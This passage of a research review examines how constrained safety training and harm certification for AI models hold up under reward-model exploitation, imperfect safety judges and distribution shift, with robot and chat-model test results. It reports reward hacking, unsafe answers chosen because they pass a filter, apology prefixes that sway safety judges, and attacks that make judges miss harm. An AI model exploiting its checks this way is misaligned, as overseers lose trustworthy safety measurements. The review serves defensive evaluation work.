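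The flaws that training exploits depend on the reward model. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 things that don't exist, such as studies, laws and towns. Models trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against another invented details much less often but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data.

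A reward model described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a related finding that adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift the preferences of safety judges by up to 98%. If a cost model has the same weakness, training could satisfy the constraint with harmful answers that begin with an apology.

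#### Searching for answers that pass a safety filter

Most of this work concerns reward models. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies learned safety checks more directly. Its system generates N answers to a prompt, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. "Safety hacking" occurs when the system returns an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe.

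They prove that the system can become almost certain to return an unsafe answer even when the filter's average error is tiny. Suppose one answer in a thousand is unsafe, passes the filter and earns more reward than any safe answer. The system returns an unsafe answer whenever the N answers include at least one of these. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 0.1% for a single answer, 63% for 1,000 answers and 95% for 3,000.

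The effect in practice was much smaller and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. A separate classifier then judged which of the selected answers were unsafe. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% for one answer to 13.4% for 256. With a newer reward model, it fell to 6.8% on the same answers with the same filter. The newer model ranked safe answers above unsafe ones more often.

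This experiment shows that a developer can't predict the result from a filter's average accuracy alone. The developer also needs to know whether the harmful answers that the filter misses earn high rewards. The experiment selects among answers without training the model, so it doesn't measure how much a Lagrangian constraint would amplify a cost model's errors.

### Can better scoring solve the problem?

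One remedy is to collect fresh labels on the trained model's answers, retrain the reward or cost model, and repeat. Safe RLHF did this over three rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the process with a gold reward model and found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained.

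More labels also help within a single round. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers using reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the gain in the learned score had no matching gain in the gold score. With 80,000 comparisons, that share fell to 17%.

A developer can instead use a more reliable judge on some answers during training. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gold reward replaced the learned reward for a random share of answers, and training subtracted a fine if the learned reward had been far too high. They set the fines so that the share checked times the size of the fine was always the same. Two other language models then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's:

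| Method | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| No checks | 66.6% |
| Random checks on 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where two reward models disagree | 73.1% |
| Using the lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |
| Penalising long answers | 60.4% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Two common remedies, combining reward models and penalising length, did worse than no checks.

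Targeted checks had the highest win rate, but a model can learn to exploit a predictable rule during training. Slightly more answers than expected, about 3.7%, fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check. The comparison with random checks did not rule out chance as the explanation.

#### Using an independent judge

Before release, a developer can score the model's answers with a different judge from the one used in training. The model won't have been trained to exploit mistakes that only the new judge makes, but the two judges may make some of the same mistakes.

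The judge may also be unreliable on unusual answers. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful after attacks on four language models, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other safety judges often performed close to chance when the attack, the attacked model or the topic changed. Because people labelled only flagged answers, the study gives better evidence about false alarms than about missed harm, but it cites earlier work in which attacks designed to fool a judge made it classify every harmful answer as safe.

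An LLM judge also may not apply the company's definition of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition that conflicted with the one they had learned.

Some methods let the judge pass difficult cases to people. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge checks whether answers are correct. If it is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it sends the answer to a human reviewer. The method uses labelled data to set how certain the judge must be to keep its error rate below a chosen limit. But a low overall error rate doesn't show that a judge can detect rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer harmless is wrong only 1% of the time.

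#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to certify a harm rate with an imperfect judge. If h is the true harm rate, then

flagged share = detection rate × h + false-alarm rate × (1 − h)

People label a small set of answers to estimate how often the judge detects harmful answers and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. The judge then labels a much larger set. Suppose the two rates are 85% and 2%. If the constraint allows 1% of answers to be harmful, a model at that limit would have 2.83% of its answers flagged. To pass, a model's flagged share must be below 2.83% by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

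With a strict limit, that margin can make the test impractical. Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones to measure its accuracy. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.8 percentage points, so the flagged share must be below about 2% for the model to pass. But the judge would wrongly flag about 2% of a harmless model's answers, so that model would fail around half the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated false-alarm rate, so having people label more harmless answers would help most.

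Under the theorem, the chance of certifying a model that violates the constraint is at most the chosen level, such as 5%, plus an error that shrinks as the data grows. The bound is therefore approximate, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inaccurate when failures are rare. They also warn developers to choose the judge using separate data, because picking whichever judge gives the best result on the test data would undermine the test.

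The human labels need to cover the finished model's answers, because the detection rate can fall during training. If it fell from 85% to 10%, a correction that still used 85% would give a harm rate of 0.6% when the true rate was 5%.

#### Checking the answers that nobody flagged

People can look for missed harm by reading a random sample of the finished model's unflagged answers. If the cost model flags 0.5% of answers and misses 15% of the harmful ones, about 0.09% of unflagged answers are harmful. If it misses 90%, the share is about 4.5%, and a sample of 100 unflagged answers would have a 99% chance of containing at least one harmful answer.

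A small sample can therefore expose a badly exploited cost model, but certifying a low harm rate takes a larger one. By the rule of three, if people read 3,000 unflagged answers and find none harmful, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of unflagged answers are harmful. Even if every flagged answer is harmful, the total harm rate is then at most about 0.6%.

This claim depends on people recognising harm. The labellers for Safe RLHF often disagreed about safety, and Feng and colleagues note that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate.

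## What remains of the guarantee when deployment inputs differ?

When deployment inputs differ from training inputs, a limit on average harm holds only in a weaker form, and only if the developer can bound the size of the difference. A limit that holds separately for each kind of prompt still holds however the mix of kinds changes. Neither limits the harm from a single prompt that a user picks because the model fails on it.

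The main theorem of constrained learning applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from, as does a test before release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees of HC-RLHF "assume a stationary prompt distribution between training and deployment". They warn that harmful prompts rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

### How far can average harm rise?

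Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in training and in deployment. Let H(x) be the expected harm of the model's answer to x, which lies between 0 and some number B. If H(x) is the same in both settings, expected harm changes by

Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · H(x)

Prompts that have become rarer can't increase this sum. Each prompt that has become more common adds at most B times its increase. The total of these increases is the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV, so

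harm in deployment ≤ harm in training + B · TV

Another bound uses the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times likelier a prompt is in deployment than in training. If the ratio is at most w for every prompt, then Q(x)H(x) is at most w · P(x)H(x), and adding up over prompts gives

harm in deployment ≤ w · harm in training

Suppose the company's model gives harmful answers to half of risky prompts and 0.1% of the others. After release, risky prompts become ten times as common, but the prompts within each kind stay the same.

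| | Harm rate | Share in training | Share in deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts | 50% | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Other prompts | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Overall harm rate | | 0.599% | 5.09% | |

The model meets a 1% limit on its harm rate in training, but its harm rate in deployment is five times that limit. The total variation distance is 9 percentage points, so the first formula gives an upper bound of 9.6% on the deployment harm rate. The density ratio is at most 10, so the second gives an upper bound of 5.99%. The total variation bound is looser because it counts all the additional risky prompts as leading to harm, when only half of them do.

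Keeping the harm rate below 1% in this example would require a total variation distance of at most 0.4 percentage points or a density ratio of at most 1.67. A company that expects density ratios of up to 10 could instead train to a limit of 0.1%, but certifying that limit takes about ten times as many test answers.

The density-ratio bound fails for scores that can be negative, such as those of the cost model in Safe RLHF. Suppose 90% of prompts lead to a cost of −5 and 10% to a cost of +15, for an average of −3. If the high-cost prompts become three times as common, the average rises to +1. The total variation bound still holds if B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

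#### Prompts that training never produced

If a prompt has zero probability in training and a positive probability in deployment, its density ratio is infinite, so the density-ratio bound places no limit on harm. This happens if, for example, a company trains only on English prompts and 2% of its users' prompts are in Zulu. The total variation bound still limits the harm rate to about 2.6% in this case, because it already includes the maximum harm the new prompts could cause.

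Density ratios can also be very large without any new prompts, because the probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If every token in a 100-token prompt is 5% more likely in deployment, the whole prompt is about 131 times more likely. Comparing kinds of prompt, as in the example, gives smaller ratios, but the result is valid only if the harm rate within each kind stays the same.

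### Which constraints hold up better?

Suppose the company separately limits the harm rate on risky prompts and the harm rate on all other prompts to 1% each. The overall harm rate is a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't exceed 1% however common risky prompts become. The model in the example would break the limit on risky prompts during training, so the company could find the problem before release.

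Each constraint can have its own distribution, and *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) uses an independent dataset for each one. The company can therefore collect risky prompts instead of relying on the few in an ordinary sample.

Certifying each group separately requires more labelled data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much is needed for a selective predictor, a system that answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. In its example, 5% of the system's answers are wrong, and the developer wants an 80% chance of certifying that at most 10% are wrong. A single group needs 179 labelled answers. With fifty groups, each needs 450 (22,500 in total), because all the certificates must be correct at once with 95% probability. If 9% of answers are wrong instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

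Limits on groups also don't protect against changes in the mix of questions within a group. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to every question about drug doses and to no other medical questions. If dose questions make up 1% of medical questions in training, the group meets a 1% limit. If they rise to 10% in deployment, the group's harm rate rises to 10%.

A pointwise constraint avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common each prompt is. If it holds exactly, it holds on any distribution that contains no new inputs. But Boero and colleagues' guarantee covers only a share 1 − ε of the training distribution, and the share covered can be smaller in deployment. If the model breaks the limit on 0.1% of training prompts, and no prompt is more than 10 times as likely in deployment as in training, the model can break the limit on up to 1% of deployment prompts.

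The table summarises how much each constraint can weaken. The column for density ratios assumes that harm can't be negative.

| What holds in training | If the density ratio is at most w | If the total variation distance is ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm is at most c | Average harm is at most wc | Average harm is at most c + Bρ |
| Average harm is at most c in every group, and only the mix of groups changes | Average harm is at most c | Average harm is at most c |
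| The limit holds on a share 1 − ε of inputs | It holds on at least 1 − wε | It holds on at least 1 − ε − ρ |
| The limit holds on all inputs except a set of probability zero | It still does | It holds on at least 1 − ρ |

### When more than the mix of prompts changes

All these bounds assume that the same prompt is as likely to lead to harm in deployment as in training. Researchers call a change in the mix of inputs alone *covariate shift*. But the relation between inputs and harm can also change. For example, a model's standard advice about two medicines becomes harmful if doctors discover that the combination is dangerous. If users ask the same questions as before, the total variation distance is zero and every density ratio is 1, so the bounds don't account for the additional harm.

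A cost model's score for a given answer doesn't change unless the developer changes the cost model. If the chat model also stays the same, the bounds apply in full to the average score. But the score may become a worse measure of harm. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) warns that a trained model may fail on a new type of prompt because its reward signal doesn't generalise. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) adds that people's preferences may drift over time. A cost model can have both problems, so the average score could stay within its limit while harm increased.

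An adversary is harder to deal with, because the adversary chooses the prompt. An average limit of c restricts the harm on a single prompt x only to c/P(x), where P(x) is the prompt's probability in the training distribution. Harm in this example can't exceed 1, so a 1% limit restricts harm only on prompts that make up more than 1% of that distribution. For a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, the bound is ten million, so the limit guarantees nothing if an adversary picks that prompt.

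The overall harm rate can stay low even if attackers receive a harmful answer every time. If they send 0.5% of all prompts and everyone else's prompts follow the training distribution, the rate rises by at most 0.5 percentage points. Attackers can also study the model after its release and change their prompts accordingly, so the deployment distribution depends on the model itself, and a company can't sample it in advance.

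### Reweighting the training data

If the company knows the density ratios, it can estimate the harm rate in deployment by weighting each labelled training prompt by its ratio. In the example, a sample of 10,000 training prompts contains about 100 risky ones, 50 of which lead to harmful answers. Each of those 50 has a weight of 10. About ten of the other prompts also lead to harmful answers, and each of those has a weight of 0.91. The weighted harm rate is 509/10,000, or 5.09%, which is the true rate in deployment.

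This estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the 100 risky prompts. Its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The company could get the same precision from about 970 labelled prompts drawn from deployment.

Training can use the same weights inside the constraint, and the theory of constrained learning still applies. But a weighted harm score can be as large as w instead of 1, which can make the sampling error in the bound w times as large. With w = 10, the slack for 10,000 prompts rises from 1.5 percentage points to 15, even in the most favourable case.

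#### Estimating the density ratios

Companies rarely know the density ratios, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment prompts from training prompts. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt a 90% probability of coming from deployment, that prompt's estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses this idea to bound the risk of language models under covariate shift. The method needs labelled examples from the original distribution, but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. It estimates the ratios, then keeps each labelled example with a probability proportional to its ratio. In the company's case, this would keep all 100 risky prompts and about 900 of the 9,900 others, which would match the mix in deployment but discard nine tenths of the labelled data. The method then loosens the bound to allow for errors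 in the estimated ratios.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to estimate the ratios, with hard constraints that keep them calibrated. On real tabular data, this worked better than unweighted training and older methods of estimating ratios. According to the paper, its certificate applies to the new distribution only if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. Reweighting also can't correct for prompts that are absent from training, because there are no labelled examples of them to reweight.

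#### A test of reweighting

Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on classifiers that identify what a user is asking for. Their dataset, CLINC, includes out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the supported categories. These made up 6.25% of the calibration pool but 18.18% of the official test set, so the official test already involved a distribution shift.

A controlled experiment varied the share of out-of-scope requests. The system was supposed to have a precision of at least 90%, where precision is the share of its answers that are correct. When 30% of requests were out of scope, the original system's precision fell to 75.3%.

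Reweighting with the true shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting with estimated ratios let it answer 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, still below the target. In practice, a developer would usually have only the estimated ratios. These experiments used small classifiers and changed only the shares of two known kinds of request, a much simpler shift than most changes in the prompts a chat model receives.

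### Constraints that cover a set of distributions

A company that doesn't know the deployment distribution can use distributionally robust optimisation, which requires the limit to hold for every distribution in a chosen set, called an ambiguity set. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) applies this to chance constraints, with an ambiguity set of distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

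The paper separately limits the probability of breaking each constraint, to keep the problem tractable. The probability of breaking at least one constraint can be much higher.

Suppose the set contains every distribution whose density ratio to the training distribution is at most w. The worst of these puts all its probability on the most harmful 1/w of the training distribution, making those prompts w times as common. The worst-case harm is therefore the average harm over those prompts. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the harm per prompt, so a limit on CVaR is a distributionally robust constraint.

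In the example with w = 10, the worst 10% of prompts are the risky 1% and another 9% from the rest. Their average harm rate is 5.09%, the same as in deployment. To keep this average at 1%, the model would have to reduce its harm rate on risky prompts from 50% to 9.1%. The table compares this with the other constraints, assuming that the harm rate on other prompts stays at 0.1%:

| Constraint with a 1% limit | Highest permitted harm rate on risky prompts |
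|---|---|
| Average over the training distribution | 90% |
| Every distribution with a density ratio of at most 10 | 9.1% |
| Each kind of prompt separately | 1% |

The extra protection makes the model less helpful, because it has to be more cautious with risky prompts even if they never become more common. The company also has to estimate the harm on individual prompts, which takes several answers per prompt.

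#### Choosing the set

The set also has to be the right size. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) explains that including many unrealistic distributions makes the model overly cautious and worsens its average performance. But if every distribution in the set must have the same possible inputs as the training distribution, the model has no protection against new kinds of input. Sets based on density ratios have this weakness.

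A set based on total variation distance does include new inputs, but the constraint quickly becomes very demanding. With a distance of 9 percentage points, some distributions in the set put 9% of traffic on the single worst prompt. To keep average harm at 1%, the model's harm rate on that prompt, and therefore on every string a user could type, can't exceed about 11%.

Researchers have also applied robust optimisation to RLHF. The goal of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* is to find provable methods that change existing algorithms as little as possible. These methods are meant to help models satisfy people's preferences on unfamiliar tasks, so a company that also limits harm would need to make that constraint robust too.

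### Fairness guarantees under demographic shift

Fairness constraints can fail when the population changes, even if the model treats each kind of person as before. Suppose a chat model refuses 2% of harmless requests from younger users and 10% of those from older users. Women make up 40% of younger users and 60% of older ones. Its developer requires the refusal rates for women and men to differ by no more than 1 percentage point.

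If 10% of users are older, the rates differ by 0.6 points and the model meets the constraint. If that share rises to half and nothing else changes, the rates differ by 1.6 points and the model violates the constraint.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with Shifty, a family of algorithms that guarantee with high confidence that certain fairness constraints will still hold after a demographic shift. The developer can specify intervals that limit how far the population may change. In the chat example, the model would pass with an interval of 5% to 15% for the share of older users, because the difference reaches 1 point only when about 19% of users are older. An interval of 5% to 50% would require a different model.

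Giguere and colleagues also reported that, with enough training data, the guarantee didn't reduce performance. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the guarantee, but they could not confirm that it didn't reduce accuracy.

#### The definition of fairness matters

Some definitions of fairness hold up better than others when inputs shift. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in both English and Spanish. It satisfies *equalised odds*, which requires both languages to have the same refusal rate for harmful requests and the same refusal rate for harmless ones. If 10% of requests in each language are harmful, the model refuses 13.5% of all requests in each, so it also satisfies *demographic parity*, which requires equal overall refusal rates.

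Now suppose the share of harmful requests in Spanish rises to 30%. If the harmful and harmless requests are each otherwise similar to those before, the model still satisfies equalised odds. But it refuses 30.5% of Spanish requests and 13.5% of English ones, so it violates demographic parity. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves both results in general. It also proves that, except in degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change. A company that wants demographic parity must therefore adjust its model whenever the shares change.

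*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much fairness violations can grow when the mix of inputs changes by a limited amount and nothing else changes. For demographic parity, a group's rate can be most sensitive to this change when it is close to 50%. A model that refuses half of all requests in some language therefore needs a larger margin than one that refuses 2%.

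### Adding a margin for the shift

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that gives the right result on a new example with a chosen probability. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, use it to decide when a program searching for the best solution to a problem can stop early. They prove that a total variation distance of ρ between the distributions of the labelled examples and the deployment inputs lowers the guaranteed probability by at most ρ. If the distance is 0.03, a 95% guarantee stays at or above 92%.

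A developer who knows ρ can compensate by calibrating for 98%, which requires a more cautious threshold and at least 49 calibration examples instead of 19. If ρ is 5 points or more, this method cannot guarantee 95%, however many calibration examples the developer uses.

Clarke and Stellato's theorem adds the same ρ to the bounds on average solution quality and average running time, but the increase for an average should be ρ times the largest possible value. With a time limit of 600 seconds, a shift of one percentage point (ρ = 0.01) can raise the average running time by 6 seconds, while the theorem allows for an increase of only 0.01 seconds.

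*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds the margin into planning a vehicle's route among moving obstacles. Ordinary conformal prediction draws a region around each obstacle's predicted path, but its guarantee fails if the obstacles start behaving differently. The robust version enlarges the regions so that the guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data, but the larger regions leave the vehicle less room to move.

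Rahaman and colleagues keep the regions small by measuring a feature of the current environment, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic calibration data for those conditions. The margin then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic data and reality. In simulations, a method that used fixed calibration data led to more safety violations. The approach requires a measurable feature that explains the shift and a reliable bound on the remaining difference. For a chat model, a shift in users' intentions would be harder to measure than a shift in the language of their prompts.

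### Collecting new labels or refusing to certify

Reweighting by inputs can't correct a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors. With a 5% change, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored precision to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. With a 10% change, it couldn't certify any answers in any run.

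New labels also arrive after the problem has started. In the same study, a monitor labelled 5% of traffic and looked for a shift at 40 checkpoints. It detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Rare harms are difficult to monitor for the same reason. Suppose a model's harm rate doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. The company would need roughly 1,300 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the increase in a single test at 95% confidence. If it labels 5% of traffic, the model will have answered about 26,000 prompts by then, more than 300 of them harmfully.

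An algorithm can instead compare unlabelled deployment inputs with the training data and refuse to certify the model if they differ too much. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, prove that this is possible for some neural networks without any assumption about how the inputs have changed. If the two input distributions are identical, the algorithm accepts with high probability. If it accepts, then with high probability the model's error in deployment is at most

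best training error + λ + ε

Here ε is a tolerance the developer chooses, and λ is the lowest total error that any single model in the class could achieve on both distributions. The guarantee applies to prediction error, not to a separate limit on harm.

The method is efficient for networks with one hidden layer and certain well-behaved training distributions. For deeper networks, the bound on the running time can grow exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, so the result doesn't provide a practical certificate for a large language model. The term λ also accounts for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the same input has a different correct answer in deployment, no model can do well on both distributions, and λ is large. The algorithm can still accept, because unlabelled inputs don't reveal the change, and the developer can't estimate λ without labels from deployment.

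## What have tests outside the training distribution found?

In tests outside the training distribution, constrained models usually stay safer than unconstrained ones, but they can exceed the limit they met in training. The evidence is thin because few published tests seem to measure the constrained quantity both before and after a distribution shift, and the most direct ones involve simulated robots, not language models.

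A complete test needs the cost limit, the model's cost in training conditions, its cost in new conditions, and an unconstrained model's cost in the same new conditions. Without the unconstrained model's cost, a rise in cost could mean either that the safety training has stopped working or that the new conditions are more dangerous for any model. Most of the tests below lack this comparison.

### Robots trained with a cost limit

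A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to choose a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such models with a Lagrange multiplier in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It incurred a cost of 1 each time it broke a safety rule, for example by colliding with something it had seen earlier, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove.

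The constraint capped the expected total cost of one attempt at a task. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success, had at the end of training. For navigation that cost was 11.6, so the limit was about 2.32. The multiplier started close to zero, and each update added 0.035 times the overshoot. The average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps.

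Zhang and colleagues then changed how the simulated homes looked, without retraining the model. The table shows the average cost per attempt:

| Model and conditions | Navigation | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (FLaRe), usual conditions | 12.4 | 7.1 | 43.4 |
| Constrained, usual conditions | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
| Constrained, new colours | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.3 |
| Constrained, new lighting | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.5 |
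| Constrained, new materials | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.2 |
| Constrained, all three changes | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.5 |

The navigation model stayed within its cost limit of 2.32 in the usual conditions but exceeded it by between 7% and 38% after every change. The limits for the other two tasks are about 1.4 and 8.7, estimated as 20% of FLaRe's test costs. New colours raised the cost above the limit in both tasks. The fetching model was already close to its limit in the usual conditions, where Zhang and colleagues give its cost as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another.

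The robot's success rate in navigation fell only slightly, from 86.5% to between 80% and 84%. A company that monitored only whether the robot finished its tasks could easily miss the extra collisions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits largely survived, because the costs remained far below those of unconstrained models in the usual conditions. That is fair as a claim about relative safety, but the navigation model no longer kept its cost within the limit set by the constraint. The bounds in the previous section don't rule this out, because the new colours never occurred in training.

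#### Changing the instructions

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested the constrained model and an unconstrained one, FLaRe, under the same shift. When they replaced words in the navigation instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's cost more than tripled, from 12.4 to 41.5, while the constrained model's rose from 1.85 to 2.51. The constrained model therefore slightly exceeded its limit, but FLaRe's cost went from about 7 times the constrained model's to about 17 times.

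They tested the constrained model with other changes to its instructions and images:

| Change | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Synonyms | 74.9% | 2.51 |
| Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.96 |
| Garbled text | 29.6% | 2.55 |
| Changed order | 19.5% | 1.29 |
| Flipped image | 62.8% | 3.54 |
| Noise in the image | 82.0% | 2.64 |

The cost exceeded the limit in five of the six cases. It stayed within the limit only under the change that did most to stop the robot completing its task. Changing the sentence structure increased the cost the most but hardly affected the robot's success.

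### A second test of the same method

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tested SafeVLA's method as a baseline for their own. They repeated two of its tasks and added one in which a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, steers around an obstacle. They ran 200 attempts for each new colour or lighting condition, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives the average cost:

| Task and method | Usual conditions | New colours | New lighting | Both |
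|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot, SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| TurtleBot, ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Home navigation, SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Home navigation, ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Fetching, SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.7 |
| Fetching, ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

The results for SafeVLA in simulated homes are close to those of Zhang and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the original increases were due to chance. The TurtleBot result is worse. In the usual conditions, an unconstrained model had a cost of 22.2, and constrained training reduced this by about a third. With new colours or lighting, the constrained model's cost rose to 22.6 or 22.7, slightly above the unconstrained model's 22.2. Tayal and Nambi do not report the unconstrained model's cost in the new conditions, so the constraint may still have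 helped there.

#### Why did ShieldVLA hold up better?

ShieldVLA trains a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid danger from its current position. If the critic estimates that it can, training rewards only progress on the task. If not, training rewards only getting back to safety, and a coefficient that works like a Lagrange multiplier controls the strength of that reward.

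SafeVLA's training weighs reward against expected cost in every situation, so progress can make up for a collision. But ShieldVLA's training does not reward progress when the robot is already in danger.

Tayal and Nambi explain the results under shift by arguing that SafeVLA can't adjust its multiplier after training, while their critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar conditions and steers the robot towards recovery. But by their own account, they deploy the trained model without a runtime shield, so the critic doesn't steer the robot either.

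Better measurement of danger may matter more than the training rule. ShieldVLA's critic learns from graded scores for features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room left to manoeuvre. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic in an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on the TurtleBot task, the cost in the usual conditions was 7.8, much closer to ShieldVLA's 6.9 than to SafeVLA's 14.6. They didn't report how this hybrid performed under new colours or lighting, which would be the best test of whether the critic or the training rule made the difference.

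Tayal and Nambi compared their own method with a competing one, and they describe their safety claims as empirical, not formal. Still, their comparison shows that cost does not have to rise under these shifts.

### When did the robots' safe behaviour carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA in 81 types of scene that differed from its training data, including hospitals and shops. Its average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe and 14.4 for the model that training started from. SafeVLA succeeded in only 39% of attempts, but FLaRe succeeded in 37%, so greater caution doesn't seem to explain SafeVLA's lower cost.

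The variety of the training scenes is a more likely reason. Zhang and colleagues trained in simulated homes drawn from a set of 150,000, with a library of 800,000 objects, and deliberately included dangerous arrangements. When they applied the same constrained training to simple one-room scenes without those hazards, the model had a cost of 5.01 on the navigation test, more than twice the limit. A model trained on the full range of scenes with a simple penalty on cost did slightly better, at 4.76.

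This experiment is the clearest evidence that the training distribution can matter more than the multiplier. A constraint penalises only the violations that occur during training, so training without cluttered tables gives a robot no penalty for knocking things off them.

In some settings a model can also stay safe by doing less. Zhang and colleagues gave the robots impossible tasks, with new goals and unfamiliar instructions. FLaRe kept moving and colliding with things, so its average cost rose to 71.7. The constrained model usually explored cautiously for a while and then stopped, so its average cost was 2.2. Stopping is sensible for a robot in a living room, but wouldn't be for a car on a motorway or a robot carrying a hot pan.

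Another apparent success is less informative, because it shows mainly that the constrained model avoided familiar hazards under new names. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify new kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as getting stuck in doorways and making objects fall. The constrained model's total cost across five new categories was 0.53, while FLaRe's costs for the same categories add up to about 8. But the original safety rules already covered 95% to 100% of the events in each new category.

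Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained model on a physical robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They first converted the camera images into estimates of where objects were, and adjusted the simulator to match the robot's movements. These steps are a reasonable way to deal with a shift, but they reduced the difference between training and deployment, so the demonstration is not evidence that the model could have handled that difference without them.

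### Tests of constrained language models

The evidence for language models is weaker, because no test includes all the measurements made in the robot experiments. The test by Chittepu and colleagues comes closest. On prompts similar to its training data, their Safe RLHF model gave 93% safe answers, up from 55% before safety training. They then used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial harmful prompts not used in training, and asked GPT-4o-mini which of two models gave the less harmful answer.

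The Safe RLHF model won 68% of comparisons with the original model, lost 12% and tied the rest. Its advantage therefore carried over to the new prompts, but the win rate doesn't show whether it still met its limit. A model that gave mildly harmful answers to every prompt would win every comparison with one that gave very harmful answers.

Constraints that emphasise the worst answers brought at most a modest further improvement on HarmBench. The version that limited the worst 10% of costs won 29% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A version whose weights rose steeply as answers got worse had a clearer lead, winning 30% and losing 21%.

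#### Direct and disguised requests

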